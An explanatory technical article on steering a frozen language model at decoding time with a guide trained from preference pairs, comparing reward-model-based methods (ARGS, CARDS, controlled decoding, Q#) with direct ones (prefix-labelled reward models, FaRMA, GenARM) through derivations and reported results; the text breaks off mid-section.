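# Training a Decoding Guide from Preference Pairs: Directly, or Through a Reward Model

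## What is a decoding guide, and what do preference pairs tell it?

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. A decoding guide is a second model that scores the possible next tokens before one is drawn, and those scores raise some probabilities and lower others. The first model is called the reference model, written π_ref, and its weights stay frozen.

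The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. This takes a lot of computation for a large model and is impossible without access to the weights. A guide needs only the model's output probabilities, and it can be far smaller than the model it steers. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter guide. However, using a guide adds computation during decoding. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) reported about 3% more computation when GPT-2 Small guided LLaMA 65B. When the same guide steered GPT-2 Large, which is much closer to it in size, decoding took 3.4 times as much computation as it did without the guide.

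A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. A rollout is a continuation of a prefix to the end of the response, sampled from the reference model.

### Reweighting the next token

One goal of *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) was to make a translation system write formal English without retraining it. Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will be formal. At each step, they multiplied the translation model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's predicted probability of a formal result with that token added, then rescaled the products to sum to one. Suppose the only candidates are "want", with probability 0.8, and "prefer", with 0.2, and the classifier gives a 0.1 chance of a formal result after "want" and 0.6 after "prefer". The products are 0.08 and 0.12, which rescale to 0.4 for "want" and 0.6 for "prefer",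 so "prefer" is now more likely.

The guide has to predict a property of the finished text, not just assess the words so far. In one of Yang and Klein's tests, the system had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". It chose "pretty", which let "clear" fall on the tenth syllable. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", so a classifier that checked only the current prefix would have had no basis for favouring it. To train the classifier to predict ahead, Yang and Klein split each labelled text into all its prefixes and gave every prefix the full text's label. Their system completed 44% of 154 couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the unguided model.

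FUDGE is one of a few similar guides from around 2021. *GeDi* (2020) used language models conditioned on a wanted and an unwanted class to estimate how likely each candidate token was to belong to the wanted class. *DExperts* (2021) steered a base model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert", trained for instance on non-toxic and toxic text. These guides targeted attributes such as topic, sentiment or toxicity, and learned from labelled examples of them. Deng and Raffel's 2023 guide was a step towards a more general method because it learned from graded ratings (2 million comments with human toxicity scores between 0 and 1), though still not from comparisons.

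All these methods come close to one rule, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states in its current form:

new probability of a token ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · exp(w · score of the prefix with that token added)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled into probabilities, and w sets how strongly the guide affects the choice of token. Most implementations add w times the score to the token's log probability, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by the exponential. Most also score only the most likely candidates, 200 of them in FUDGE. Some methods don't guide every step. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got their best trade-offs between quality and compute by steering only 20% to 80% of tokens, at the points where the reference model was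 most uncertain. The methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### The exact score

To say what the score ought to be, one needs a goal. The standard one rewards good responses and charges for straying from the reference model. Write x for the prompt, y for a complete response and r(x,y) for its reward. The aim is to find the distribution π over responses that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

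where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The number η is the price of moving away, so a smaller η means stronger guidance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging at all: a learned reward is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and without the charge the model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

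This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/η) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the objective and collecting terms gives η·log Z(x) − η·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with pointing out this solution for language models in 2022, and traces its form to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

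To see what η does, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 20% of the time. The solution is then right 40% of the time with η = 1, 65% with η = 0.5, and 93% with η = 0.25.

π* is a distribution over whole responses, and there are far too many to list. One could instead sample whole responses from the reference model and keep each with probability proportional to exp(r/η). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of attempts this takes can double with each additional token, even when the ideal guide never more than doubles the probability of any single token. So there is a lot to gain from guiding token by token, if we can get the right token scores.

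The solution itself determines them. Take a prefix s and a candidate token a. The probability that π* writes a after s is the total probability of all responses that begin with s and then a, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out in the rescaling. In the numerator, each response contributes its reference probability times exp(r/η). That reference probability splits into three factors: the probability of s (again common to all candidates), the probability of a given s, and the probability of the rest. Summing over every possible "rest", weighted by how likely the reference model is to write it, is simply averaging over rollouts. Hence

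π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · (average of exp(r/η) over rollouts from s followed by a)

The soft value, written Q(s,a), is η times the logarithm of that average. The formula then becomes π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/η), which is the general rule above with w = 1/η and the soft value as the score. Sampling this way reproduces π* exactly. FUDGE's classifier fits the same pattern. If a finished text gets weight 1 when it has the attribute and 0 otherwise, the average over rollouts is the probability of ending up with the attribute.

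Two tokens with the same average reward can have different soft values. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while token B leads to 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Both average 0.5, but with η = 0.25 the soft value is 0.5 for A and 0.83 for B, so the exact guide multiplies B's probability by a factor nearly four times as large as A's. Favoring B is right because the same guide also acts on the tokens after B, where it raises the chance of a reward of 1 to 98%.

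### Why no backward recursion is needed

In most sequential decision problems, we cannot write the value of an action as a single average like this. The textbook method works backwards from the last step, computing each step's values from those of the step after. For a robot whose wheels may slip, the value of driving forward is the immediate reward plus the plain average of the soft values of the places where it might end up. Each soft value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The plain average keeps the logarithm at one step from cancelling the exponential at the step before, so the steps cannot be combined into one average.

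In text generation, appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, so the plain average covers only one item and disappears. The remaining averages of exponentials are nested one inside another to the end of the response, and they collapse into a single average. Zhou and colleagues base their method on this known result and point out that it turns training a guide into ordinary supervised learning. Training then consists of running the reference model from a prefix, recording the reward at the end, and fitting the guide to the recorded rewards. The target stays fixed, whereas methods that learn from their own changing estimates are notoriously unstable with neural networks.

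Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the collapsed formula gives overly optimistic values when outcomes depend on chance the agent can't control. A small chance of a huge payoff dominates the average, as though the agent could choose the outcome. This problem doesn't arise when a model generates text, because the only randomness is in drawing the tokens, and a guide can change the probabilities of those draws.

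### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

All of this assumes that somebody can supply r(x,y). That is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but nobody has such a function for "a helpful reply". People can instead compare responses. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one the annotator, human or automatic, preferred. Rafailov and colleagues note that such judgements are easier to collect than expert-written answers, and *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adds that they are generally easier to obtain than absolute scores.

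Getting from comparisons to rewards takes an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which equals the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. This formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. For example, it rules out circular preferences, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

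To fit a reward function to a set of pairs, one chooses the function that makes the observed labels most likely. In practice that means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the function scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes dominate the training. A single label shows only which response was preferred, not by how much. The size of the gap has to come from frequencies, such as 88 out of 100 annotators choosing the same response, or from the model generalising across many similar pairs.

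Preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding the same amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves the gaps between those rewards unchanged, so rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same labels as rewards of 103 and 101. As a result, no number of pairs can show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another.

The missing constant f(x) does not affect a guide. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such a constant have the same solution π*, because the extra factor exp(f(x)/η) appears in every term and in Z(x) and cancels. At the level of tokens, the constant raises the soft value of every candidate by f(x), and the rescaling removes it. A guide only has to rank and space the candidates at one point in one text, so it does not need the constant. Multiplying the rewards, however, does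 change the guide. Doubling every reward raises a predicted preference of 0.88 to 0.98 and has the same effect on the guide as halving η.

### From whole responses to prefixes

The main difficulty is that annotators compare finished responses, while a guide has to score unfinished ones. Asking annotators to compare fragments instead does not help much. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that people find partial text hard to compare, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

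A reward function fitted on complete responses also can't be relied on to score prefixes. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a function may give a prefix any score, because the training loss doesn't include prefixes. In their example, the function returns zero for every prefix and the correct reward once the response is complete. It fits the preference data perfectly, but as a guide it doesn't steer the reference model until the last token.

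In principle, whole-response labels are enough. The soft value of a prefix is an average over complete responses, so a reward for complete responses and a reference model to sample from determine it. But computing it afresh at each step is impractical. With ten candidate tokens per step and eight rollouts for each, a 300-token response would take 24,000 completions. Hu and colleagues describe an alternative that needs less computation, which is to train on the reward of one observed response as the target for all of its prefixes. They point out that this target is noisy, since the same prefix could have ended in many other ways. Since 2023, researchers have used two methods to get values for prefixes from labels on whole responses.

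The two-stage route first uses the loss above to fit a reward model to the preference pairs, so that the model gives each complete response a single score. A guide then learns from these scores, typically by predicting from a prefix what score the finished text will get. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) built an early guide this way from human comparisons of chatbot replies and of summaries, although it predicts the plain average reward rather than the soft value. Q#, the method of Zhou and colleagues, also takes this route when its reward comes from a fitted model.

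The direct route trains the guide on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 how to fine-tune a language model this way. Later that year, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* combined a small fine-tuned model with a large base model during decoding, and obtained most of the gains in factual accuracy that fine-tuning the large model would have brought. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) train a guide whose next-token log probabilities add up to a score for the whole response, so a label on two finished responses adjusts the score of every token in them. Bobbili and colleagues instead collect new comparisons as the guide trains, each between two completions of the same prefix.

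## How does a fitted reward model become a guide?

A reward model scores finished responses, but a guide has to score the next token of an unfinished one. The simplest solution is to run the reward model on the unfinished text anyway. Other methods finish the text first and score the result with the reward model, or train another model to predict the reward model's final score from the unfinished text.

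### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for the whole text instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network to lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs.

In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) fitted their reward model to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers marked which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model from this fine-tuned model on the dataset's 112,000 training pairs. The reward model scored the preferred reply higher in 74.58% of the pairs kept out of training.

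That accuracy is better than it sounds, because annotators disagree. If the true rewards of two replies differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators will choose the better one only 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would reach only 73% accuracy on such pairs. Developers use this accuracy to choose between versions of a reward model, as Mudgal and colleagues did for controlled decoding. But it is measured only on complete responses, so it doesn't show how the model will score half a sentence.

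### Scoring unfinished text

Khanov and colleagues' method, ARGS, still runs the reward model on unfinished text. At each step, it takes the k most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text separately, and computes the reward of each extended text. A token's total is the language model's score for it plus the reward multiplied by a weight w. ARGS picks the token with the highest total or samples one with probabilities that depend on the totals. It requires no second stage of training.

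With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the guided replies had an average reward 19.56% higher than replies from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 rated them better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings are the more independent evidence, since the reward figure comes from the same model used to guide decoding. Increasing w raised the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the text as a whole.

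We would expect such a decline if a high score for a prefix doesn't reliably lead to a high score for the finished text. Rashid and colleagues proved that training on complete responses doesn't determine the scores of prefixes, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. In their example, the reward model gives no guidance, but a reward model that fits the data perfectly could do worse by giving its lowest scores to the most promising openings and steering the reference model away from them.

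However, the proof concerns what the data allow, and training may well produce more sensible prefix scores. A neural network scores prefixes and complete responses with the same weights. It also trains on responses of many lengths, so the first 60 tokens of a long reply may look much like a short reply it has learned to score. One has to measure how well its scoring carries over to prefixes.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, measured how well a reward model's score for a partial reply predicts its score for the finished reply. Llama 3.1 8B replied to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, and a small reward model trained on human preferences scored the text after each block. The correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two scores put a pair of texts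 in the same order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. This means the partial and final scores agreed on the order of about 71% of pairs after one block and 92% after three.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same trend with LLaMA-7B. The longer the prefix, the more closely its score tracked the final score. The correlation was clearly higher when the prefix ended at a natural break in meaning than when it ended after a fixed number of tokens.

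So in practice the scores of prefixes are far from arbitrary. But the high figures are less impressive than they look, because replies in the block experiment had at most 128 tokens, so most of the text is already there after three blocks. The figure for the first block matters more, because Quamar and colleagues found that the variance in reward between alternative blocks fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. A guide can therefore improve the reward most at the opening, where the reward model also predicts the final score least well.

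A correlation of 0.51 is still useful. Quamar and colleagues generated several candidates for each block and kept the one with the highest reward. When they used most of a fixed compute budget on the opening blocks, Llama 3.1 8B's guided replies beat its unguided ones 78% of the time, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. An even split gave 76%, and using most of the budget on the later blocks gave 72%.

None of this tests the comparison that ARGS relies on, which is between prefixes that differ only in their last token. Choosing between two different 32-token blocks is much easier, so a reward model could do that quite well and still give mostly noise when comparing those prefixes. The best evidence on single tokens is indirect. When Rashid and colleagues used ARGS to steer summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 for unguided summaries.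 In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, although the margins of error were larger than the difference.

### Completing the text before scoring it

Giving the reward model only finished text avoids the problem of scoring prefixes. The exact method would sample many completions from the reference model for every candidate token, which is too slow. Transfer Q\*, the method in *Transfer Q Star* (2024), needs fewer completions because it takes them from a better model. It assumes that this model, called the baseline, has already been fine-tuned for the reward in question. For each candidate token, the baseline completes the response, and the reward model's score for the result becomes the token's value.

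This might work because the soft value also equals the average reward of completions drawn from the ideal distribution π*, minus η times their KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a good ending in one of every twenty completions. Estimating the soft value from its rollouts takes dozens of samples, because the rare good ending dominates the average of exponentials. A model close to π* produces that ending almost every time, so one or two completions are enough. Transfer Q* averages the rewards of these completions but leaves out the KL term, so even with a perfect baseline its scores would be somewhat higher than the soft value, most of all for tokens whose good endings are rare under the reference model.

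The method needs a fine-tuned baseline, which is a drawback because avoiding fine-tuning was one of the main reasons to use a guide. Its "indirect" version can reuse an existing model that was fine-tuned for a different reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which calls Transfer Q* the most prominent approximation of its kind, applies it to several rewards at once and assumes a separate baseline for each. Decoding also takes a lot of compute. With ten candidates per step and one completion for each, the baseline must generate about 81,000 tokens to produce a 128-token response.

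Li and colleagues avoid most of this cost by extending the text only as far as the next natural break. Their method, CARDS, relies on the observation that language models are usually confident in the middle of a phrase and unsure at the start of a new one. It works as follows:

1. The reference model writes tokens until its uncertainty about the next one passes a threshold, or until the segment reaches 32 tokens.
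2. The reward model scores the whole text so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score reaches a target, CARDS keeps the segment. If it falls short, CARDS keeps it with probability exp((score − target)/β), and otherwise discards it and samples another.
4. The target rises as the text grows, because longer texts tend to get higher scores.

With their setting of β = 0.7, a segment that falls short by 0.7 has a 37% chance of surviving.

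To write a 128-token reply with LLaMA-7B, CARDS needed on average 833 runs of the language model and 39 of the reward model. ARGS needed only 128 runs of the language model but 5,120 of the reward model. CARDS took 76 minutes to write 100 replies and ARGS took 239. ARGS scored 40 candidates per token in this comparison, which puts it at a slight disadvantage, because Khanov and colleagues got almost the same quality with 10.

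GPT-4 rated the LLaMA-7B replies 5.26 out of 10 without a guide, 5.82 with ARGS and 6.28 with CARDS. With Mistral 7B the ratings were closer together, at 7.05, 7.57 and 7.65. CARDS raised the average reward of Mistral's replies from 5.05 to 12.49 when the reward model that guided decoding also scored the replies. A different reward model gave the unguided replies 6.05, the CARDS replies 6.14 and the ARGS replies 2.05, so most of the large gain was specific to the first reward model. A similar check gave more support to the gains for LLaMA-7B, with scores of 1.58 for no guide, 2.94 for ARGS and 3.89 for CARDS.

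Exactly where the segments break doesn't seem to matter much. When Li and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop, GPT-4 rated the Mistral replies slightly higher (7.80 instead of 7.66), though the language model had to run about 55% more often.

The exact rule for accepting a segment in CARDS uses the soft value of the text so far. Li and colleagues approximate the soft value by the average reward of the reference model's completions, and then approximate that average by the reward model's score for the unfinished text. The first approximation is also central to controlled decoding. Li and colleagues' correlations support the second.

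### Training a value model on scored rollouts

A value model takes a prefix and predicts the reward of the finished text. With it, one completes responses once, during training, instead of every time one decodes.

In controlled decoding, the reference model generates responses to training prompts, and the reward model scores each one. The value model then trains on every prefix of every response to predict the response's final score, with squared error as the loss. These scores are noisy targets, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean. If four completions of a prefix score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy targets leads to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true averages as targets.

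Another version, called CD-Q, can learn from responses that the reference model didn't write. Its target for a prefix is the value model's own prediction one token later, averaged over all possible next tokens according to the reference model's probabilities. The real reward enters only at the end of the response, and training carries it back to earlier prefixes. The target therefore changes as the value model trains, a problem that the collapsed formula for the soft value avoids.

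Once trained, the value model can steer each token in the usual way. Mudgal and colleagues also apply it to blocks of tokens. The reference model generates K alternative blocks, and they keep the one with the highest value. This can reach the same reward as choosing the best of many complete responses while using up to ten times fewer samples.

The extra training may not always help. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, summaries from controlled decoding had an average reward of 0.32, well below the 1.57 of ARGS, which had no value model. On a dataset of general instructions, the two averages were close, at −0.04 and 0.01. Each average covers only 100 responses, but they show that a value model can guide decoding less well than a reward model that was never trained on prefixes.

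### Mean value and soft value

Controlled decoding steers by the mean reward of the rollouts, while the exact guide uses the soft value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the mean is the right score for maximizing, at each token, the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model at that token. This objective assumes that the reference model will write everything after that token, although the guide will steer the later tokens too.

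Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show what goes wrong. The first token leads to a left or right branch. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model picks each branch half the time and η = 0.1.

The mean value is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right. Dividing by η and taking exponentials gives weights of exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0.5) = 1.65. Mean-value guidance therefore goes left 2.72/4.37 = 62% of the time.

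The soft value on the left is also 0.1, because the reward there never varies. On the right, the average of exp(r/η) is

0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95 · exp(0) ≈ 1,102

and the soft value is 0.1 · log(1,102) ≈ 0.70. The weights are now 2.72 and 1,102, so the exact guide goes right 99.8% of the time.

Going right is worthwhile because both guides also act at the next step, where each raises the chance of the ending with reward 1 from 5% to 99.9%. The overall average reward is 0.075 without a guide, 0.44 with mean-value guidance and 0.997 with the exact guide.

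Stronger guidance makes the mean-value guide worse. At η = 0.01 it goes left 99% of the time, and its average reward drops to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues prove that as η approaches zero it always goes left. It can also diverge further from the reference model than a policy that earns more reward. If the reference model goes left only 1% of the time, always going left gives a reward of 0.1 at a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6, while always taking the path to the reward of 1 gives a KL divergence of about 3.0.

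The soft value is approximately the mean reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2η. The variance term favors prefixes whose outcomes vary, since a guide can pick out the good outcomes later. If all completions of a prefix score about the same, or if η is large, the soft value and the mean are nearly equal, and the choice between them hardly matters.

### How Q# learns the soft value

Q#, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains a guide on the whole distribution of rewards and computes the soft value from that. Each round goes like this:

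1. Pick a random point in the response and let the current guided model write everything up to it. In their experiments, the reference model wrote the whole response in the first round.
2. Let the reference model finish the response without a guide.
3. Record the reward of the finished response.
4. Pair that reward with every prefix from the switching point onwards, and add these examples to the data from earlier rounds.
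5. Fit the guide to all the data, so that it predicts from a prefix how likely each possible reward is.
6. Repeat with the new guide.

The guided model generates the start of each text so that the guide trains on the kind of prefixes it will score in use. A guide trained only on the reference model's text could be accurate there but unreliable on the texts it steers towards. The reference model has to generate the endings because the soft value is an average over the reference model's rollouts. For the same reason, the reward is paired only with prefixes after the switch to the reference model.

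When an answer is either right or wrong, the reward distribution is described by a single number, the probability p that the final answer will be right. The soft value is then η · log(p · exp(1/η) + 1 − p). For other rewards, the guide can divide the reward range into bins and predict a probability for each. The predicted distribution doesn't depend on η, so one can change the strength of the guidance during decoding without retraining.

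Zhou and colleagues collected 16 attempts at each training question and dropped the questions where all 16 were right or all were wrong. Two rounds were enough, with the second raising accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on validation problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Recording the reward for every prefix after the switch, rather than only the first, added 1.8 points. During decoding, the guide scores only the 20 most likely tokens, all in one pass.

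They also prove that the guided model approaches π* as the rounds continue, as long as the guide's network can represent the true reward distribution. For right-or-wrong rewards, the guarantee weakens as the reference model's chance of success falls, which makes sense because a guide can't learn much from rollouts that nearly all fail.

### Q# against controlled decoding

On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, Q# answered 78.4% of the problems correctly and controlled decoding 77.8%, up from 69.1% without a guide. The difference of 0.6 points is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The difference in KL divergence is much larger, at 2.65 for Q# and 6.39 for controlled decoding. Roughly speaking, a typical response was 14 times as likely under the Q#-guided model as under the reference model, and about 600 times as likely under controlled decoding. Zhou and colleagues found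 the same pattern with a newer model and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Test and reference model | Accuracy, no guide | Accuracy, controlled decoding | Accuracy, Q# | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
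| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The right-or-wrong reward probably explains why the accuracies are so close. Under this reward, the mean and the soft value both rise with p, so they always rank the candidate tokens in the same order, and the reversal in the tree can't happen. The two guides still differ in how strongly they favour the better token. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 40% of the time and another 20% of the time. At η = 0.1, the exact guide favours the better token by a factor of 2, and mean-value guidance favours it by a factor of 7.4. Mean-value guidance therefore moves further from the reference model than it needs to. It is also harder to tune. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance, the KL divergence of controlled decoding rose sharply and its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model, while Q# stayed stable.

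The small gain in accuracy may not come from the soft value. Zhou and colleagues point out that controlled decoding also differs from Q# in that it trains on a fixed dataset and with squared error. In their tests on the GSM8K validation problems, switching Q# to squared error lowered its score by 0.9 points, and leaving out the second round lowered it by 1.2. On a synthetic path-finding task, where the first step decides whether the answer is right, controlled decoding did about as well as Q#.

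Q# assumes a known reward. In the mathematics experiments, the reward came from checking the final answer, so there was no reward model and no preference data. The results show how well the second stage can work when the first is perfect. The algorithm could also use a reward model's scores. Zhou and colleagues only mention chat as a possible application, but Bobbili and colleagues later tested Q# with a learned reward. The proof that Q# approaches π* would still hold with a learned reward, but π* would then be the ideal distribution for the reward model's scores, including its mistakes.

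### Using the guide with another reference model

A reward model scores only the text, whichever model wrote it, so ARGS and CARDS can use one reward model to steer several reference models. However, the reward model and the reference model may split text into tokens differently. Li and colleagues found that ARGS produced worse replies when they did, possibly because adding one token for the reference model doesn't always add one for the reward model.

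A value model depends more on its reference model, because it predicts how that model's rollouts will end. If a prefix sets up a difficult calculation, a strong model might finish it correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the prefix has a different value for each model. Rashid and colleagues conclude that each new reference model needs new rollouts and a retrained value model. Mudgal and colleagues report that their value model also helped a reference model whose rollouts it had not been trained on. Both can be right, because a prefix that tends to end well for one model will often end well for another. The values are no longer exact for the new model, but a guide can be useful as long as it still scores the better tokens higher.

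## How can existing preference pairs train a guide with no separate reward model?

A guide can learn from preference pairs alone because the responses and their labels already exist. Training is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, whereas a value model needs a reference model to generate rollouts and a reward model to score them. The methods differ in how they get token scores from the labels. Some give every prefix the label of its full response. Others define a response's score as the sum of its token scores, and still others compare a preference-tuned language model with its untuned version.

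### Giving each prefix the label of its response

Rashid and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models can give prefixes arbitrary scores, proposed a simple fix in the same 2024 paper: train on prefixes as well. If annotators preferred one response to another, its first token counts as preferred to the other's first token, its first two tokens as preferred to the other's first two, and so on. FUDGE did much the same with class labels. For prefixes of length i, the loss on a pair is

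−log σ(V(first i tokens of the preferred response) − V(first i tokens of the other response))

where V is the guide's score. Using every prefix would make the dataset enormous, so they train on a random sample 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original dataset. In their summarization experiment, the guide began as an ordinary reward model, which they trained for one more epoch on prefixes. The decoding rule is the usual one, with V as the score. The guide has to run once for each candidate token, which meant ten runs per step in their experiments.

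V scores prefixes, although nobody compared the prefixes themselves. Rashid and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, σ(V(p) − V(q)) is the probability that a response beginning with p beats a response beginning with q, averaged over the ways in which the dataset's responses continue from p and q.

This differs considerably from the soft value. Suppose responses that begin with A always have a reward of 0, while those that begin with B have a reward of 4 half the time and −4 the other half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B each win half of their comparisons, so the guide scores them equally. If the reference model also writes B's two endings equally often, the soft value with η = 1 is 0 for A and 3.3 for B, and the exact guide favours B by a factor of 27.

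A single score also can't always match all the win probabilities. For example, a third opening, C, that always leads to a reward of 2 would beat A 88% of the time but B only 56% of the time. If A and B have equal scores, though, the scores imply that C beats both equally often. The result of Rashid and colleagues therefore holds only when the win probabilities are consistent with one another. Otherwise, training finds a compromise between them.

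Rashid and colleagues also prove that their sampling rule doesn't reproduce a single ideal distribution. The scores for prefixes of 20 tokens define one ideal distribution, and the scores for prefixes of 21 tokens define another. The probability of the 21st token is proportional to a ratio of these two distributions, which may disagree about the first 20 tokens. Rashid and colleagues accept this to keep the method fast enough to use, since the exact token probabilities require the sum over continuations that Q# estimates from rollouts.

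### The objection to inherited labels

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticize their own earlier method with a counterexample in which one prompt has four responses. The best response and two poor ones begin with the token A, and a middling response begins with B. In the dataset's three pairs, the best response beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. So A beats B once and loses twice. The guide learns that A has a one in three chance of beating B, gives A a score 0.69 lower than B's, and steers the reference model away from the best response.

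The trained guide's low score for A can be right when guidance is weak. Suppose the rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the middling one and 0 for the poor ones, and the reference model generates the three endings of A equally often. With η = 0.1, the soft value of A is 0.89, so the exact guide scores A above B. With η = 1, it is 0.45, and the exact guide scores B above A, as the trained one does. A more serious problem is that the trained guide's score depends on how many pairs happen to contain each continuation. Adding more pairs in which the poor responses are rejected would lower A's score further, even if the reference model almost never generated those responses.

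The remedy is to score a prefix by the best response that can follow it. Searching all the continuations is impossible, so the 2025 method, FaRMA, imposes a condition on neighbouring prefixes instead. The score of a prefix should equal the highest score available after one more token:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix with that token added)

If this condition holds at every step, the score of the best complete response carries back to the first token. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss, half the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. The second loss uses prefixes of the preferred responses and needs no labels. In the counterexample, A now gets the score of the best response and B gets the score of the middling one.

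Taking the maximum would be slow if the guide had to run separately for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA therefore uses a language model's architecture, which outputs a number for every possible next token in one pass. This also speeds up decoding, with a summary taking 53 runs of the guide on average, compared with 584 for the 2024 method.

Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, FaRMA scores no prefix higher than one that can lead to the best response. They argue that a value shouldn't depend on the reference model, since that is the model one wants to improve. But the standard objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, so the exact score depends on it. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 once in a thousand rollouts and to 0 otherwise, while another always leads to 0.9. FaRMA scores the first opening higher. With η =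 0.5, that opening's soft value is only 0.003, because the guide would probably fail to steer the reference model to the rare good ending. The soft value approaches the best reachable reward as η approaches zero, so FaRMA's target is right for very strong guidance and too optimistic otherwise.

### GenARM: a reward made of token scores

Xu and colleagues don't label prefixes at all. In their method, GenARM, the guide is a language model π_r, and the reward of a response is the log probability that π_r gives it:

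r(x,y) = log π_r(y|x) = Σ log π_r(token | prefix)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. They call this an autoregressive reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this sum in place of the single score:

−log σ(β_r · log π_r(preferred response) − β_r · log π_r(other response))

The constant β_r sets how large a gap in log probability corresponds to a given strength of preference. After training on harmlessness labels, the guide gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one reply and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in another, although the annotators had not marked individual words. Training took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model of about the same size.

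During decoding, the guide's probabilities multiply those of the reference model:

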